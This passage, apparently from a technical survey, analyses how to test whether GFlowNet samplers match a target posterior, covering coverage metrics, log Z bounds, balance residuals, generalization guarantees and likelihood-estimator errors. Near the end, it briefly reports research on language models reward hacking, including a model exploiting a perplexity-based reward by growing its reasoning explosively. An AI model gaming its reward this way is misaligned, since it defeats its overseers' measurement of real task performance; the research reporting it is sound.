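Suppose at least β theories come up too often and at least β too rarely, as one would expect in a large space. One of these groups contains at most N/2 theories, and its errors add up to TV. The β largest errors in that group therefore add up to at least 2β/N of TV, and multiplying their sum by N/(2β) gives at least TV. So the right-hand side is an upper limit on TV even without FCS, and adding FCS only loosens the limit. In the running example with pairs, the right-hand side is exactly 0.15.

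Using a finite number of sets adds another term to the bound, √(2 log(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of sets and δ is the accepted chance of error. In some of their experiments, da Silva and colleagues used 32 sets of up to 128 theories, which makes this term alone 0.43 at 95% confidence. The practical case for FCS is based on the measured correlations rather than the bound.

The choice of sets matters as much as their number. The theorem that FCS detects every error requires every set to have a positive probability, but da Silva and colleagues form their sets from batches of trajectories drawn with a fixed policy. If that policy is the trained sampler, the test rarely includes the theories that the sampler rarely draws. For example, the sampler that enters {C, D} once in a million draws produces almost only A and B, in the correct ratio of 2 to 1, so FCS is almost zero while TV is 0.4. Thirty-two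 batches of 128 draws have only a 0.4% chance of including C or D. If C did appear in one batch, FCS would rise to only about 0.01, because the other 31 batches would still contribute nothing.

Selecting pairs uniformly would raise FCS to 0.26 for this sampler. But with millions of theories, uniformly selected sets consist almost entirely of bad ones, so FCS measures whether the sampler has the right proportions among theories that hardly matter. A better selection would include good theories from sources other than the sampler.

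### Lower and upper estimates of log Z

Another approach estimates log Z twice, once from the sampler's trajectories and once from the target's. Let Q again be the distribution of trajectories traced back from the target, and let w(τ) be the ratio R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/P<sub>F</sub>(τ). The true log Z\* then lies between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_F}[\log w]=\log Z^*-\text{KL}(P_F\,\|\,Q)\ \le\ \log Z^*\ \le\ \log Z^*+\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_F)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log w]$$

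Statisticians call the left-hand average the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and the right-hand one the evidence upper bound (EUBO). On-policy training settles log Z at the ELBO. Subtracting the ELBO from the EUBO cancels the unknown log Z\*, so the gap between them is the sum of the two KL divergences. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most half the square root of this gap.

For the undertrained sampler, the bounds are 2.253 and 2.357, on either side of log 10 (2.303). The gap of 0.104 limits TV to at most 0.161, close to the true 0.15. For the sampler that has lost {C, D}, the lower bound is log 6 (1.79) and the upper bound is 7.16. A gap this large is a clear warning, although almost all of it comes from the upper bound.

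*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recommends the upper bound as a measure of mode collapse because it averages over the target, where each missing theory contributes a very large ratio. A missing mode reduces the lower bound by only a limited amount.

But the upper bound, like the certificate in the previous section, requires samples from the target, and only five of the 12 problems in the benchmark that Blessing and colleagues assembled have them. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (da Silva, da Silva and Mesquita, 2024) describes a substitute that reweights the sampler's own trajectories to resemble the target. Reweighting can't recover a branch that is missing from those trajectories. If every available trajectory leads to A or B, the ratio is 6 on all of them, and any weighted average of log w is log 6. The upper bound then equals the lower one, so the gap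 is zero even though both are below the true value.

Some recent comparisons use approximate reference samples. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) reports that the gap for a simulated cluster of 13 atoms was 1.5 for its own method and 12.5 for a sampler trained with trajectory balance alone. Because the reference samples were not exact draws from the target, they could miss one of its modes, and that omission would not have widened the gap.

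Exact samples are available for simulated data. If someone draws a theory from the prior and generates data from it, that theory is an exact draw from the posterior for those data. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) uses such draws to get accurate upper bounds. They come from the exact posterior, though, so they can replace draws from the estimator's posterior only if the estimator's likelihoods are right. (Calibration tests also use simulated data, for a different purpose.)

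The gap can also be too large. Blessing and colleagues note that intermediate steps loosen both bounds, because the bounds compare whole trajectories instead of finished theories. For example, the correct fertilizer and rain sampler above has a gap of 0.32 when paired with a backward policy of 1/2 and 1/2, even though its TV is zero.

### Effective sample size and separate searches

Effective sample size (ESS) is a common health check that needs only the sampler's draws. With w(x) = R(x)/P(x), it is

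$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_P[w]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}$$

ESS is 1 when the ratio w is the same for every theory drawn. It is 0.89 for the undertrained sampler. The sampler that has lost {C, D} is much worse, but its measured ESS will usually be 1.00, because w is 6 for both A and B. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a continuous example in which a sampler reproduced one of eight modes exactly. The sampler's ESS was 0.99, although it missed 87% of the target.

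Comparing estimates of Z can reveal theories that the sampler misses, but not wrong proportions among the theories it reaches. ESS has the opposite limitation. Xu proves that the average of w estimates the true Z times the share of the target that the sampler covers. For a sampler confined to A and B, the average is 6, like the learned Z, so an independent estimate would again reveal the missing theories. But the undertrained sampler reaches every theory, so its average equals the true Z, 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10, even though its proportions are wrong.

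Xu's own method looks for modes without using the sampler. An optimizer climbs to peaks of the target from many random starting points, and the curvature at each peak gives an estimate of the probability around it. Xu compares these estimates with the share of the sampler's draws that land near each peak. On several artificial targets, the method measured the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the compute needed for training. It relies on derivatives of the target, which don't exist when theories are built from discrete pieces, so a GFlowNet version would need a different way to search and to estimate the probability of a cluster.

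A separate search with R starts will also often miss a mode that each start has less than a 1/R chance of reaching. Xu also proves that, for continuous targets, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing mode, because two targets can have the same values at every point checked and differ greatly elsewhere. Theories pose a similar problem, since we can't be certain about unscored theories from the scores of others.

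Other papers combine several measures. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports ESS together with coverage of a fixed reference set, since high coverage doesn't show that the proportions are right. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) uses a task with a complete list of correct answers, and reports how many of them the sampler found and how closely the frequency of each symbol at each position matches its frequency in the list. These frequencies can all be right while the combinations of symbols are wrong, as with arrows in causal graphs.

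### Mode counts, top-k averages and "accuracy"

Many GFlowNet papers instead measure how good the sampled objects are. One such measure is the mode count, the number of different high-scoring objects found. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, for example, draws samples every ten training iterations and adds any new modes to a running total. A mode found once stays in that total even if the sampler never produces it again. A mode drawn half the time also counts the same as one drawn once in a million samples.

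A top-k average is the mean score of the k best objects found. In the running example, the top-2 average is 3.5 for any sampler that has drawn A and C at least once. An optimizer that only searches for high scores could do very well on both measures without sampling in proportion to score. Both are reasonable for drug discovery, where the aim may be a varied list of promising molecules, but they don't measure fit to a posterior.

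Shen and colleagues introduced a measure that does refer to the target. They compare the mean score of the sampler's draws with the mean score under the target distribution. Later papers, including *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023), cap the ratio at 1 (or 100%) and call it accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}=\min\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}[R(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)]},\,1\right)$$

In the running example, the target mean is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3. The table shows the measure for five wrong samplers.

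| Sampler | TV | Mean score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws in proportion to squared scores | 0.13 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Undertrained | 0.15 | 3.13 | 1 |
| Draws all four equally often | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| Has lost {C, D} | 0.40 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Always draws C | 0.70 | 3.00 | 1 |

Only the third-best sampler has an accuracy below 1. The cap hides any excess of high-scoring theories, which mode collapse typically produces. Removing the cap would not expose the sampler that always draws C, because its mean is exactly right. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the means can agree even if the probability of every object is wrong.

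They also compared the whole distribution of sampled scores with the target's, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of fit. This would detect the sampler that always draws C, but it can't distinguish between theories with the same score. On the grid with 16 equal clusters, a sampler that reproduced only one cluster, but did so perfectly, would have almost the right distribution of scores but a TV of 15/16.

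Shen and colleagues designed the comparison of means to detect a different failure, drawing low-scoring objects too often, and it detects that well. On a task with 65,536 DNA strings, training with trajectory balance used 800,000 samples, 12 times the number of strings, and the mean still settled at 98% of the target. On another DNA task with about a million strings, it reached only 78%. Apart from sampling noise, a ratio below 1 proves that the sampler is wrong, but a ratio of 1 is weak evidence that it is right. Da Silva and colleagues later measured perfect accuracy for samplers whose training was provably unsound.

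## Using the training loss as the test

The balance residual is also the quantity that training minimizes. A small residual after training could mean that the sampler matches the estimator's posterior, or only that training reduced the residual in some other way. To rule out the second explanation, we need to know where the residual's inputs come from and how the trajectories were chosen.

### Who supplies each input

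For a whole trajectory τ that ends at theory x, the residual is

$$\log Z+\log P_F(\tau)-\log R(x)-\log P_B(\tau\mid x)$$

Only the score R(x) comes from outside the sampler. The table assumes that the estimator no longer changes.

| Input | Who supplies it | How to fix or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Estimator and prior | Take it directly from the estimator |
| Forward policy | Sampler | None needed, since this is what the check tests |
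| Z | Sampler | Use the variance of log-ratios, or an independent estimate |
| Flows through unfinished states | Sampler | Use whole trajectories |
| Backward policy | Sampler, if learned | Fix it before training |

The ratio R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/P<sub>F</sub>(τ) is an estimate of Z from a single trajectory, and a fully balanced sampler gives the same value on every trajectory. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, therefore trained a sampler to minimize the variance of its logarithm:

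$$L_{\text{var}}=\text{Var}_\tau\left[\log\frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)}{P_F(\tau)}\right]$$

*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) explains that log Z is the same for every trajectory, so it shifts all the values equally and drops out of the variance. Zhang and colleagues needed to avoid estimating Z because their sampler had to schedule many different computations, each with its own Z. An accurate network for log Z is hard to train, and a wrong estimate can reverse the direction of a gradient. For example, the undertrained sampler in the running example draws C 19% of the time instead of 30%. If it estimated Z at 20, the forward side for C would be 3.75, above the score of 3, so each draw of C would train the sampler to draw C even less often. A sampler that answers queries about many datasets faces the same difficulty, because each dataset has its own P(data).

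The variance avoids false alarms caused by a wrong estimate of Z. It is zero for a sampler whose only mistake is to estimate Z at 20, and 0.09 for the undertrained sampler. But the variance equals the mean squared residual under the Z that best fits the measured trajectories, so it can't reveal an error that a change in Z could offset. For example, the sampler that has lost the branch {C, D} has an on-policy variance of only 0.00018.

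A learned backward policy can compensate for errors in a similar way. It can't balance every trajectory of a wrong sampler, as shown earlier, but nobody measures every trajectory. In the fertilizer and rain example, "fertilizer only" and "rain only" each have a score of 2, and "both" has a score of 6. Suppose the sampler almost always starts with fertilizer, so the measurements include only the trajectory that stops there and the one that goes on to add rain. If the backward policy assigns probability b to the fertilizer route to "both", these trajectories balance when their flows are 2 and 6b.

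| b | Z | Draw "fertilizer only" | Draw "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The residuals are zero in every row, but only the last row has the correct ratio, with "both" coming up three times as often as "fertilizer only". A learned backward policy could end up at any of these rows. Fixing b at 1/2 leaves only one possibility, which is wrong because half of the score of "both" is assigned to a route that the sampler never takes. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) treats this unobserved flow as a training problem and moves backward probability towards the routes the sampler has already taken. That would push b towards 1 and correct the ratio between the two visited theories, but the sampler would still never produce "rain only".

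For a check, it is better to fix the backward policy and draw trajectories from it. With b at 1/2, half of the backward trajectories from "both" pass through rain and have large residuals. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) describes one suitable rule, which makes all trajectories to a theory equally likely. If n(s) is the number of ways to reach state s, the rule is P<sub>B</sub>(s | s′) = n(s)/n(s′). For causal graphs, this is the fixed backward policy described earlier, in which each arrow is equally likely to have been the last one added. The engineers have to train the sampler with the same backward policy, because otherwise even a correct sampler would have nonzero residuals.

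### Zero loss for the wrong distribution

Detailed balance also needs the flow into each finished theory to equal its score. Da Silva and colleagues studied what happens without this restriction in two kinds of sampler, forward-looking GFlowNets and LED-GFlowNets (for "learning energy decompositions"). Normally the score enters only at the end of a construction. These methods split log R(x) into one contribution per step, which comes from a formula in the first method and a learned network in the second. The sampler then learns only the remaining flow, F̃, which should be 1 at every finished theory. If the code lets the network learn these final values too, zero loss everywhere implies

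$$P(x)\propto R(x)\,\tilde F(x)$$

Da Silva and colleagues prove this by multiplying the step equations along a trajectory, as in the earlier proof for detailed balance, except that F̃(x) remains next to R(x) at the end.

The loss does not restrict F̃(x) to 1. In the running example, values of 1/4, 1/2, 1/3 and 1 for A, B, C and D make all four products equal to 1, so a sampler with zero loss would draw the four theories equally often.

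This mistake seems to have occurred in published experiments. The LED-GFlowNet paper's main author confirmed to da Silva and colleagues that its set-generation code did not fix the final flows, but said that the other experiments were correct. That code was based on the earlier forward-looking work.

Da Silva and colleagues then trained both methods with learned final flows and compared them with an ordinary sampler trained by trajectory balance. They calculated the "accuracy" that Shen and colleagues introduced, which compares the mean score of the draws with the target mean and stops at 100%:

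| Task | LED, final flows learned | Forward-looking, final flows learned | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Bags (sets with repeats) | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| DNA sequences | 100% | Not tested | 97% |

The unsound samplers also found more high-scoring objects. Only flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), which compares proportions within small sets of theories, showed that trajectory balance was closer to the target. The unsound samplers' results varied widely between runs, as expected when many different distributions have zero loss.

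Rerunning the training code to check these samplers would have repeated the mistake. Calculating the variance of log-ratios from the original scores, without any learned flows, would have revealed it. This variance is 0.27 for the sampler that draws A, B, C and D equally often.

### What a stalled loss shows

Training often stalls at a loss above zero. To find out what this implies about the sampler, Hu and colleagues split the residuals into two parts. A small change in the network's parameters shifts the residuals on many trajectories in some pattern. The first part is what these patterns can reproduce, and the gradient depends only on this part. The second part is orthogonal to all of the patterns, so it adds to the loss without affecting the gradient.

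Some samplers that use graph neural networks have only the second part. These networks compute a description of each node from its neighbors, and da Silva and colleagues prove that the networks can't distinguish certain pairs of steps. The sampler must give both steps the same probability, even if they lead to different theories. In one experiment, two such steps led to graphs with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and the sampler drew both equally often throughout training.

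Under trajectory balance, only Z could adjust here. Its best value is 0.6, which makes both forward sides 0.3 and the residuals log 3 and −log 3, or 1.10 and −1.10. Changing Z shifts both residuals by the same amount, so it can't reduce their average square of 1.21. The gradient is zero, but the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4. The network learned the correct proportions when da Silva and colleagues also gave it the graph that each step would produce.

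Hu and colleagues use the split to limit the sampling error at any point in training:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)+\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)\ \le\ c_\nu\left(\sqrt{\kappa}\,\epsilon+\frac{M}{\lambda}\,\|\nabla L\|\right)$$

Here c<sub>ν</sub> and the coverage factor κ are the same as in their earlier bound, ε is an upper limit on the size of the second part, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. M is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the residuals where sampler and target disagree. λ is small if some parameter changes have little effect on the measured residuals.

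If the sampler stores a separate number for every step instead of using a neural network, ε is zero. A zero gradient then proves the sampler is correct, provided κ is finite and the conditions on M and λ hold. For a neural network, ε is generally unknown, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage and conditioning assumptions still need to be checked in practice.

The loss may therefore stall because the network cannot represent the correct sampler, because λ is so small that a large error produces a tiny gradient, or because the training trajectories miss a branch. The level at which the loss settles is better evidence than the stall itself. Engineers can test the first explanation by training a larger or different network to see whether the loss settles lower.

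### Theories kept out of training

Engineers usually test a machine learning model on data held out of training. New trajectories from a GFlowNet are a weak substitute because they mostly resemble the training trajectories. A stricter test holds some theories out of training altogether.

Suppose engineers exclude D from training in the running example. The residuals on A, B and C are zero whenever the sampler draws them with probabilities 4/Z, 2/Z and 3/Z, for any Z above 9. D gets the remaining probability, which is 0.1 if Z is 10 and 0.5 if Z is 18. The training loss is zero in both cases, so D's probability depends entirely on how the network generalizes. The residual on D is zero in the first case and log 9, or 2.2, in the second.

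In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024), Krichel, Malkin and colleagues hid about three-quarters of the positions on small grids and measured how well samplers reconstructed the full distribution. Samplers trained with detailed balance did slightly better than those trained with trajectory balance. When they hid every position beyond a certain distance from the start, one sampler located all the hidden modes correctly, but another did worse on the positions furthest from its training region.

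*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) used 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes and excluded about 10% from training. Excluding a graph also meant excluding every graph that could be built from it. Samplers trained on the rest still ranked the excluded graphs well. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.96 with the true ones across three tasks and three balance losses. However, Atanackovic and Bengio point out that a good ranking doesn't show how much total probability the excluded graphs receive.

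They also found that some samplers predicted scores well but failed to reproduce the target distribution, even with no graphs excluded. The predicted score of a graph is the estimated flow through it times the probability of stopping there. Comparing it with the true score is the detailed balance test for the exit step, so a sampler can have small residuals on the last steps and still sample from a badly wrong distribution. They trained these samplers on trajectories drawn backward from a dataset. Atanackovic and Bengio did not test generalization in samplers that train on their own draws, because it is hard to hide theories from a sampler that explores freely.

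### Guarantees from a sample

Da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, derive the first generalization guarantees for GFlowNets that are tight enough to be informative. They use PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit a model's expected error by its measured error plus a penalty for fitting the sample. In a simple form, their bound is

$$\text{FCS}\le\widehat{\text{FCS}}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2}},\qquad \eta=\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}$$

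In this formula, P is a distribution over the trained network's parameters, Q is a distribution chosen without using the m test trajectories, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The group used 18,000 of its 30,000 trajectories to choose Q and evaluated the bound on the other 12,000. At 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.02 if P and Q are identical and about 0.2 if the KL divergence between them is 1,000. The bounds were informative on all four tasks the group tried.

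The guarantee applies to FCS but not to the training loss, because standard PAC-Bayesian theorems require a bounded loss and squared residuals have no upper limit. It also assumes that the trajectories are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas GFlowNets usually train on trajectories from a sampler that keeps changing.

Even then, the guarantee covers only theories that the fixed distribution includes. In an example by da Silva, Souza and colleagues, the sampler builds sets of numbers, but the training trajectories never include the number 1. If each set contains 3 of 32 numbers, 91% of all possible sets remain. In an experiment with about that share, the sampler failed to learn the right distribution because its training contained no information about how the number 1 affects the score. Testing it on more trajectories of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

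Krichel and colleagues do limit the residual on theories that the sampler neglects, but they assume that Z is known. If no squared residual exceeds M and the on-policy average is ℓ, their result states that

$$\text{average squared residual under the target}\ \le\ \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}\,\ell^{1/4}+\ell$$

For the sampler that has lost {C, D}, using the true Z of 10 gives a limit of 84, and the actual average is 67. Using the sampler's own estimate of 6 gives a limit of 15, but the actual average is 72. The limit can therefore fail without the assumption about Z, and a sampler that learns Z from its own draws doesn't satisfy that assumption.

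### Choosing a checkpoint by its residual

During training, engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to use. If they choose the one with the lowest measured residual, that measurement will tend to be too low. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true mean squared residual of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.01. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.031 on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new trajectories removes this bias.

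A more serious problem is that choosing the sampler with the lowest on-policy average can favor a bad one, and new on-policy trajectories don't correct this. As shown earlier, the sampler that has lost {C, D} has a far lower average than a much better sampler, so engineers who used this rule would pick the one with the missing branch.

Some guarantees can remain valid when engineers choose among networks. PAC-Bayesian bounds do because they hold for every P at once. The certificate from Lei and colleagues, which uses trajectories from both the sampler and the target, can cover 20 checkpoints if we divide the accepted chance of error among them. In the earlier example with 1,000 trajectories of each kind, this raises the limit on TV only from 0.111 to 0.117.

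### An audit that uses the known zero

Despite these problems, the balance loss has an advantage over most training losses. The lowest possible loss for a language model depends on how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly, so it is hard to judge how close a given loss is to the best possible one. For a GFlowNet, the target value is zero, and the theorem proved earlier states what zero on every trajectory means. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, restate it for samplers that learn both Z and the backward policy. Training can't satisfy this complete condition with a wrong sampler, however hard it optimizes. (It may not be able to satisfy the condition at all, since, as Deleu notes, the network must be able to represent the solution.)

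An auditor can keep this advantage by applying the same equation to inputs and trajectories that training did not adjust. Before training, the engineers fix the backward policy and set aside several families of theories. After training, the auditor takes the scores directly from the estimator and calculates R(x)P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x)/P<sub>F</sub>(τ) on three kinds of trajectory: the sampler's own draws, backward trajectories from the theories set aside, and backward trajectories from good theories found by other searches. The calculation uses no learned Z or state flow. For the sampler that has lost {C, D}, a trajectory to A gives 6 and a trajectory to C gives 4 million, so two trajectories are enough to show the error.

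The auditor should report the highest and lowest ratios as well as the variance, because a few extreme values may not be visible in an average. One drawback of this design is that a fixed backward policy can slow training, as it did on the 64 × 64 grid described earlier. Another is that the sampler may handle the excluded theories poorly. The engineers can train on those theories after the audit, but they then need to set aside new ones for the next audit and train a new sampler without them.

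## Errors in the likelihood estimator that the sampler inherits

The audit described above takes its scores from the estimator, so a sampler that reproduces wrong scores will pass it. In the GFlowNet literature, Dall'Antonia and colleagues use "true reward" to mean the score that engineers supplied for training, whether or not that score is correct.

### A balanced sampler with the wrong posterior

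Let R<sub>exact</sub>(x) be the score that theory x would have with the correct likelihood, Z<sub>exact</sub> the sum of these scores, and π<sub>exact</sub> the exact posterior. The sampler and the estimator each have an error relative to these values:

$$a(x)=\log P(x)-\log \pi_{\text{exact}}(x),\qquad b(x)=\log R(x)-\log R_{\text{exact}}(x)$$

If only one trajectory leads to each theory, the residual is log Z + log P(x) − log R(x). Substituting the two definitions gives

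$$\text{residual}(x)=a(x)-b(x)+\log\frac{Z}{Z_{\text{exact}}}$$

The last term is the same for every theory, so the residual depends on the two errors only through their difference. With several trajectories per theory, the residual has one more term, which compares the sampler's forward and backward probabilities for the different ways to build x. This term doesn't involve the exact likelihood either. Training the sampler can't change b while the estimator stays fixed, so the sampler can bring every residual to zero only by making a equal to b, up to a constant.

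Suppose the exact score of D in the running example is 6, but the estimator gives 1. The other three scores are correct, so the estimated scores add up to 10 instead of 15.

| Theory | Exact score | Estimated score | Exact posterior | Sampler | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.267 | 0.4 | log 1.5 | 0 | log 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.2 | log 1.5 | 0 | log 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | log 1.5 | 0 | log 1.5 |
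| D | 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | log (1/4) | log (1/6) | log 1.5 |

The sampler estimates Z at 10, so the constant is log(10/15), which cancels log 1.5. The residual is zero for all four theories, but the total variation distance between the sampler and the exact posterior is 0.3, and the sampler draws the most probable theory least often.

A sampler that drew from the exact posterior would fail the check. With Z at 15, its residual would be zero on A, B and C but log 6, or 1.79, on D, and further training would lower D's probability. Lowering the residual can therefore make a sampler worse. For example, a sampler that draws all four theories equally often has a TV distance of 0.2 from the estimator's posterior and 0.17 from the exact one. Training it to perfect balance would make it match the estimator's posterior, which would nearly double its distance from the exact one.

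The limits on TV in earlier sections, including the 1 − e<sup>−2c</sup> of Lei and colleagues, all apply to the sampling error, which is the sampler's distance from the estimator's posterior. By the triangle inequality, the sampler's distance from the exact posterior differs from the estimator's own error by at most the sampling error. If a certificate limits the sampling error to 0.11 in this example, the sampler's TV from the exact posterior is between 0.19 and 0.41.

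### How small errors add up over many observations

If every log-score error is between −ε and ε, the estimator's posterior can't be very wrong. Each score is then within a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> of its exact value, and so is the sum of the scores. Each theory's probability is therefore within a factor of e<sup>2ε</sup>. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Proxy*, use this argument to bound the error of a learned backward policy, and the same algebra applies here:

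$$\text{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{exact}})\le\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}{2}$$

For ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.11. The theorem from *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* lowers it to tanh(ε/2), or 0.05. As with residuals, only the range of the errors matters. In the example, b ranges from −1.79 to 0, so the limit is tanh(1.79/4), or 0.42. The actual TV is 0.3.

Keeping ε at 0.1 is hard when there is a lot of data. The likelihood of many independent observations is the product of their probabilities, so the log-likelihood is a sum, and a consistent error in each term grows with the number of terms. Suppose two theories deserve equal probability, but the estimator makes each observation 0.01 nats too improbable under one of them. (Nats are units of natural log-probability, and 0.01 nats is an error of about 1% in the probability.)

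| Observations | Total bias in nats | Factor by which the odds shift | Posterior probability of the underestimated theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.000045 |

To keep the total error within 0.1 nats over 1,000 observations, the bias per observation has to stay below 0.0001 nats, or 0.01% of the probability.

The most harmful errors are systematic and differ between theories, as they would if a network handled one style of theory slightly worse than another. An error that is the same for every theory makes Z wrong but leaves the posterior correct. Independent random errors mostly cancel. If their typical size is 0.01 nats per observation, they add up to about 0.3 nats over 1,000 observations, which shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.4.

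Real evidence also accumulates, so a theory that is better by 0.1 nats per observation would still score higher despite a bias of 0.01 nats per observation against it. But if its real advantage is only 0.005 nats, the same bias makes it score lower. After 1,000 observations, the correct odds are about 150 to 1 in its favor, while the estimated odds are about 150 to 1 against it. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the system more confident in the wrong theory.

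### Overestimated theories come up too often

Overestimates affect the sampler more than underestimates of the same size, because the sampler draws a theory more often when the estimator overestimates its likelihood. For example, an estimator might correctly give 9,900 poor theories a score of 1, but give a score of 100 to another 100 theories whose exact score is also 1. Those 100 theories then have a total score of 10,000, against 9,900 for the rest, so a sampler that draws theories in proportion to their scores would draw them about half the time, even though they are only 1% of the theories.

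The effect holds for any pattern of errors. The logarithm of π(x)/π<sub>exact</sub>(x) is b(x) plus a constant. As in the theorem from Hu and colleagues, adding the two directions of KL divergence cancels the constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{exact}}}[b]=\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{exact}})+\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{exact}}\,\|\,\pi)\ \ge\ 0$$

The average overestimation is therefore higher among theories drawn from the estimator's posterior than among theories drawn from the exact one, unless the two posteriors are identical. In the four-theory example, the averages are −0.18 and −0.72 respectively. The estimator doesn't overestimate any theory in that example, but the sampler still draws the underestimated theory too rarely.

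The effect grows with the spread of the errors. Suppose the log-score errors across a large number of equally good theories follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average error among the sampler's draws is then σ². With σ = 2, the estimated likelihood of a typical draw is too high by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. An engineer who tests the estimator on randomly chosen theories would find no average bias.

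Experiments with language models suggest that the amount and quality of training data matter here. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats one reward model as the truth, trains imitations of it, and selects the responses that an imitation scores highest. The true reward of the selected responses can fall as selection becomes stronger, and this happened more when the imitation had less training data or noisy labels. The paper suggests that with fewer examples, a model's errors vary more sharply from one input to the next, which corresponds to a larger σ.

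Such errors do more harm in a system that maximizes the score than in one that samples in proportion to it. In the example with 10,000 theories, a maximizer would return an overestimated theory every time instead of half the time. But moderate errors can matter more for a sampler. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which classifies reward errors in reinforcement learning, finds that a mediocre reward for a bad output can slow training because the system stalls near that output. In a balanced GFlowNet, a bad theory with a mediocre score keeps its share of the draws permanently, and a million such theories can together be drawn more often than one good theory.

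Generators can exploit probability estimates as well as rewards. *NOVER* (2025) trains a language model with a reward calculated from perplexity, a measure of how well a network predicts a text. Without additional safeguards, the model exploited flaws in this reward, and its reasoning could grow explosively in length.

### A noisy estimator

An estimator may also return a different answer each time. For example, it might estimate a likelihood from a few randomly chosen patterns of skipped doses in a drug trial. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, show that a GFlowNet trained on squared log-ratios then learns to sample in proportion to

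$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}[\log R(x)]\right)$$

The best constant prediction under a squared loss is the average of the targets, which here are logarithms of scores. If a theory's estimated score is 1 or 9 with equal chance, the average logarithm is (log 1 + log 9)/2 = log 3, so the sampler treats the score as 3. The average score is 5, which is the value a Bayesian calculation should use if the noisy estimates are right on average.

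Noise distorts the posterior because it doesn't reduce every theory's score by the same factor; the reduction is larger for theories with noisier estimates. A theory whose score is always 5 would be sampled 1.67 times as often as one whose score alternates between 1 and 9, even though both average 5. Theories that leave many hidden details to chance are likely to have noisier likelihood estimates, so this effect would make them seem less probable than they are.

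Unlike a fixed error, noise shows up in the residual. Even the best sampler has a residual of log 3 or −log 3 on the noisy theory, so its loss there can't fall below 1.21. Scoring the same theory twice would also reveal the noise. Engineers can reduce the noise's effect by averaging several estimates before taking the logarithm. With two estimates, the effective score in the example rises from 3 to 3.9, and it approaches 5 as the number of estimates grows.

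Zhang and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of the flow along each step. They tested it on grids where some high-scoring regions are risky, returning a score of only 0.1 in 30% of visits. Where the usual score is 2.6, the average is 1.85, but an ordinary GFlowNet would treat the score as 0.98. Knowing the distribution lets the user choose how much weight to give bad outcomes. The version that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes entered the risky regions least often and still found all the safe high-scoring ones.

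### How engineers train a likelihood estimator

Different ways of training the estimator lead to different errors. If examples with known scores exist, engineers can train a network to predict the scores, as they do with docking scores for molecules. If a simulator exists, they can generate data from many theories and train a network to give high probability to what each theory produced. The network then learns mostly from data typical of each theory, but during inference it has to score one real dataset under every theory, and that dataset is very atypical for most of them.

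For theories with hidden details h, such as the skipped doses in the drug trial, the likelihood is the sum

$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})=\sum_h P(h\mid\text{theory})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory},h)$$

Jain and colleagues describe learning such a sum by drawing a random h from the theory, calculating P(data | theory, h), and training a network to predict the result with a squared-error loss. With enough capacity and training, the network's output converges to the average over h, which is the likelihood.

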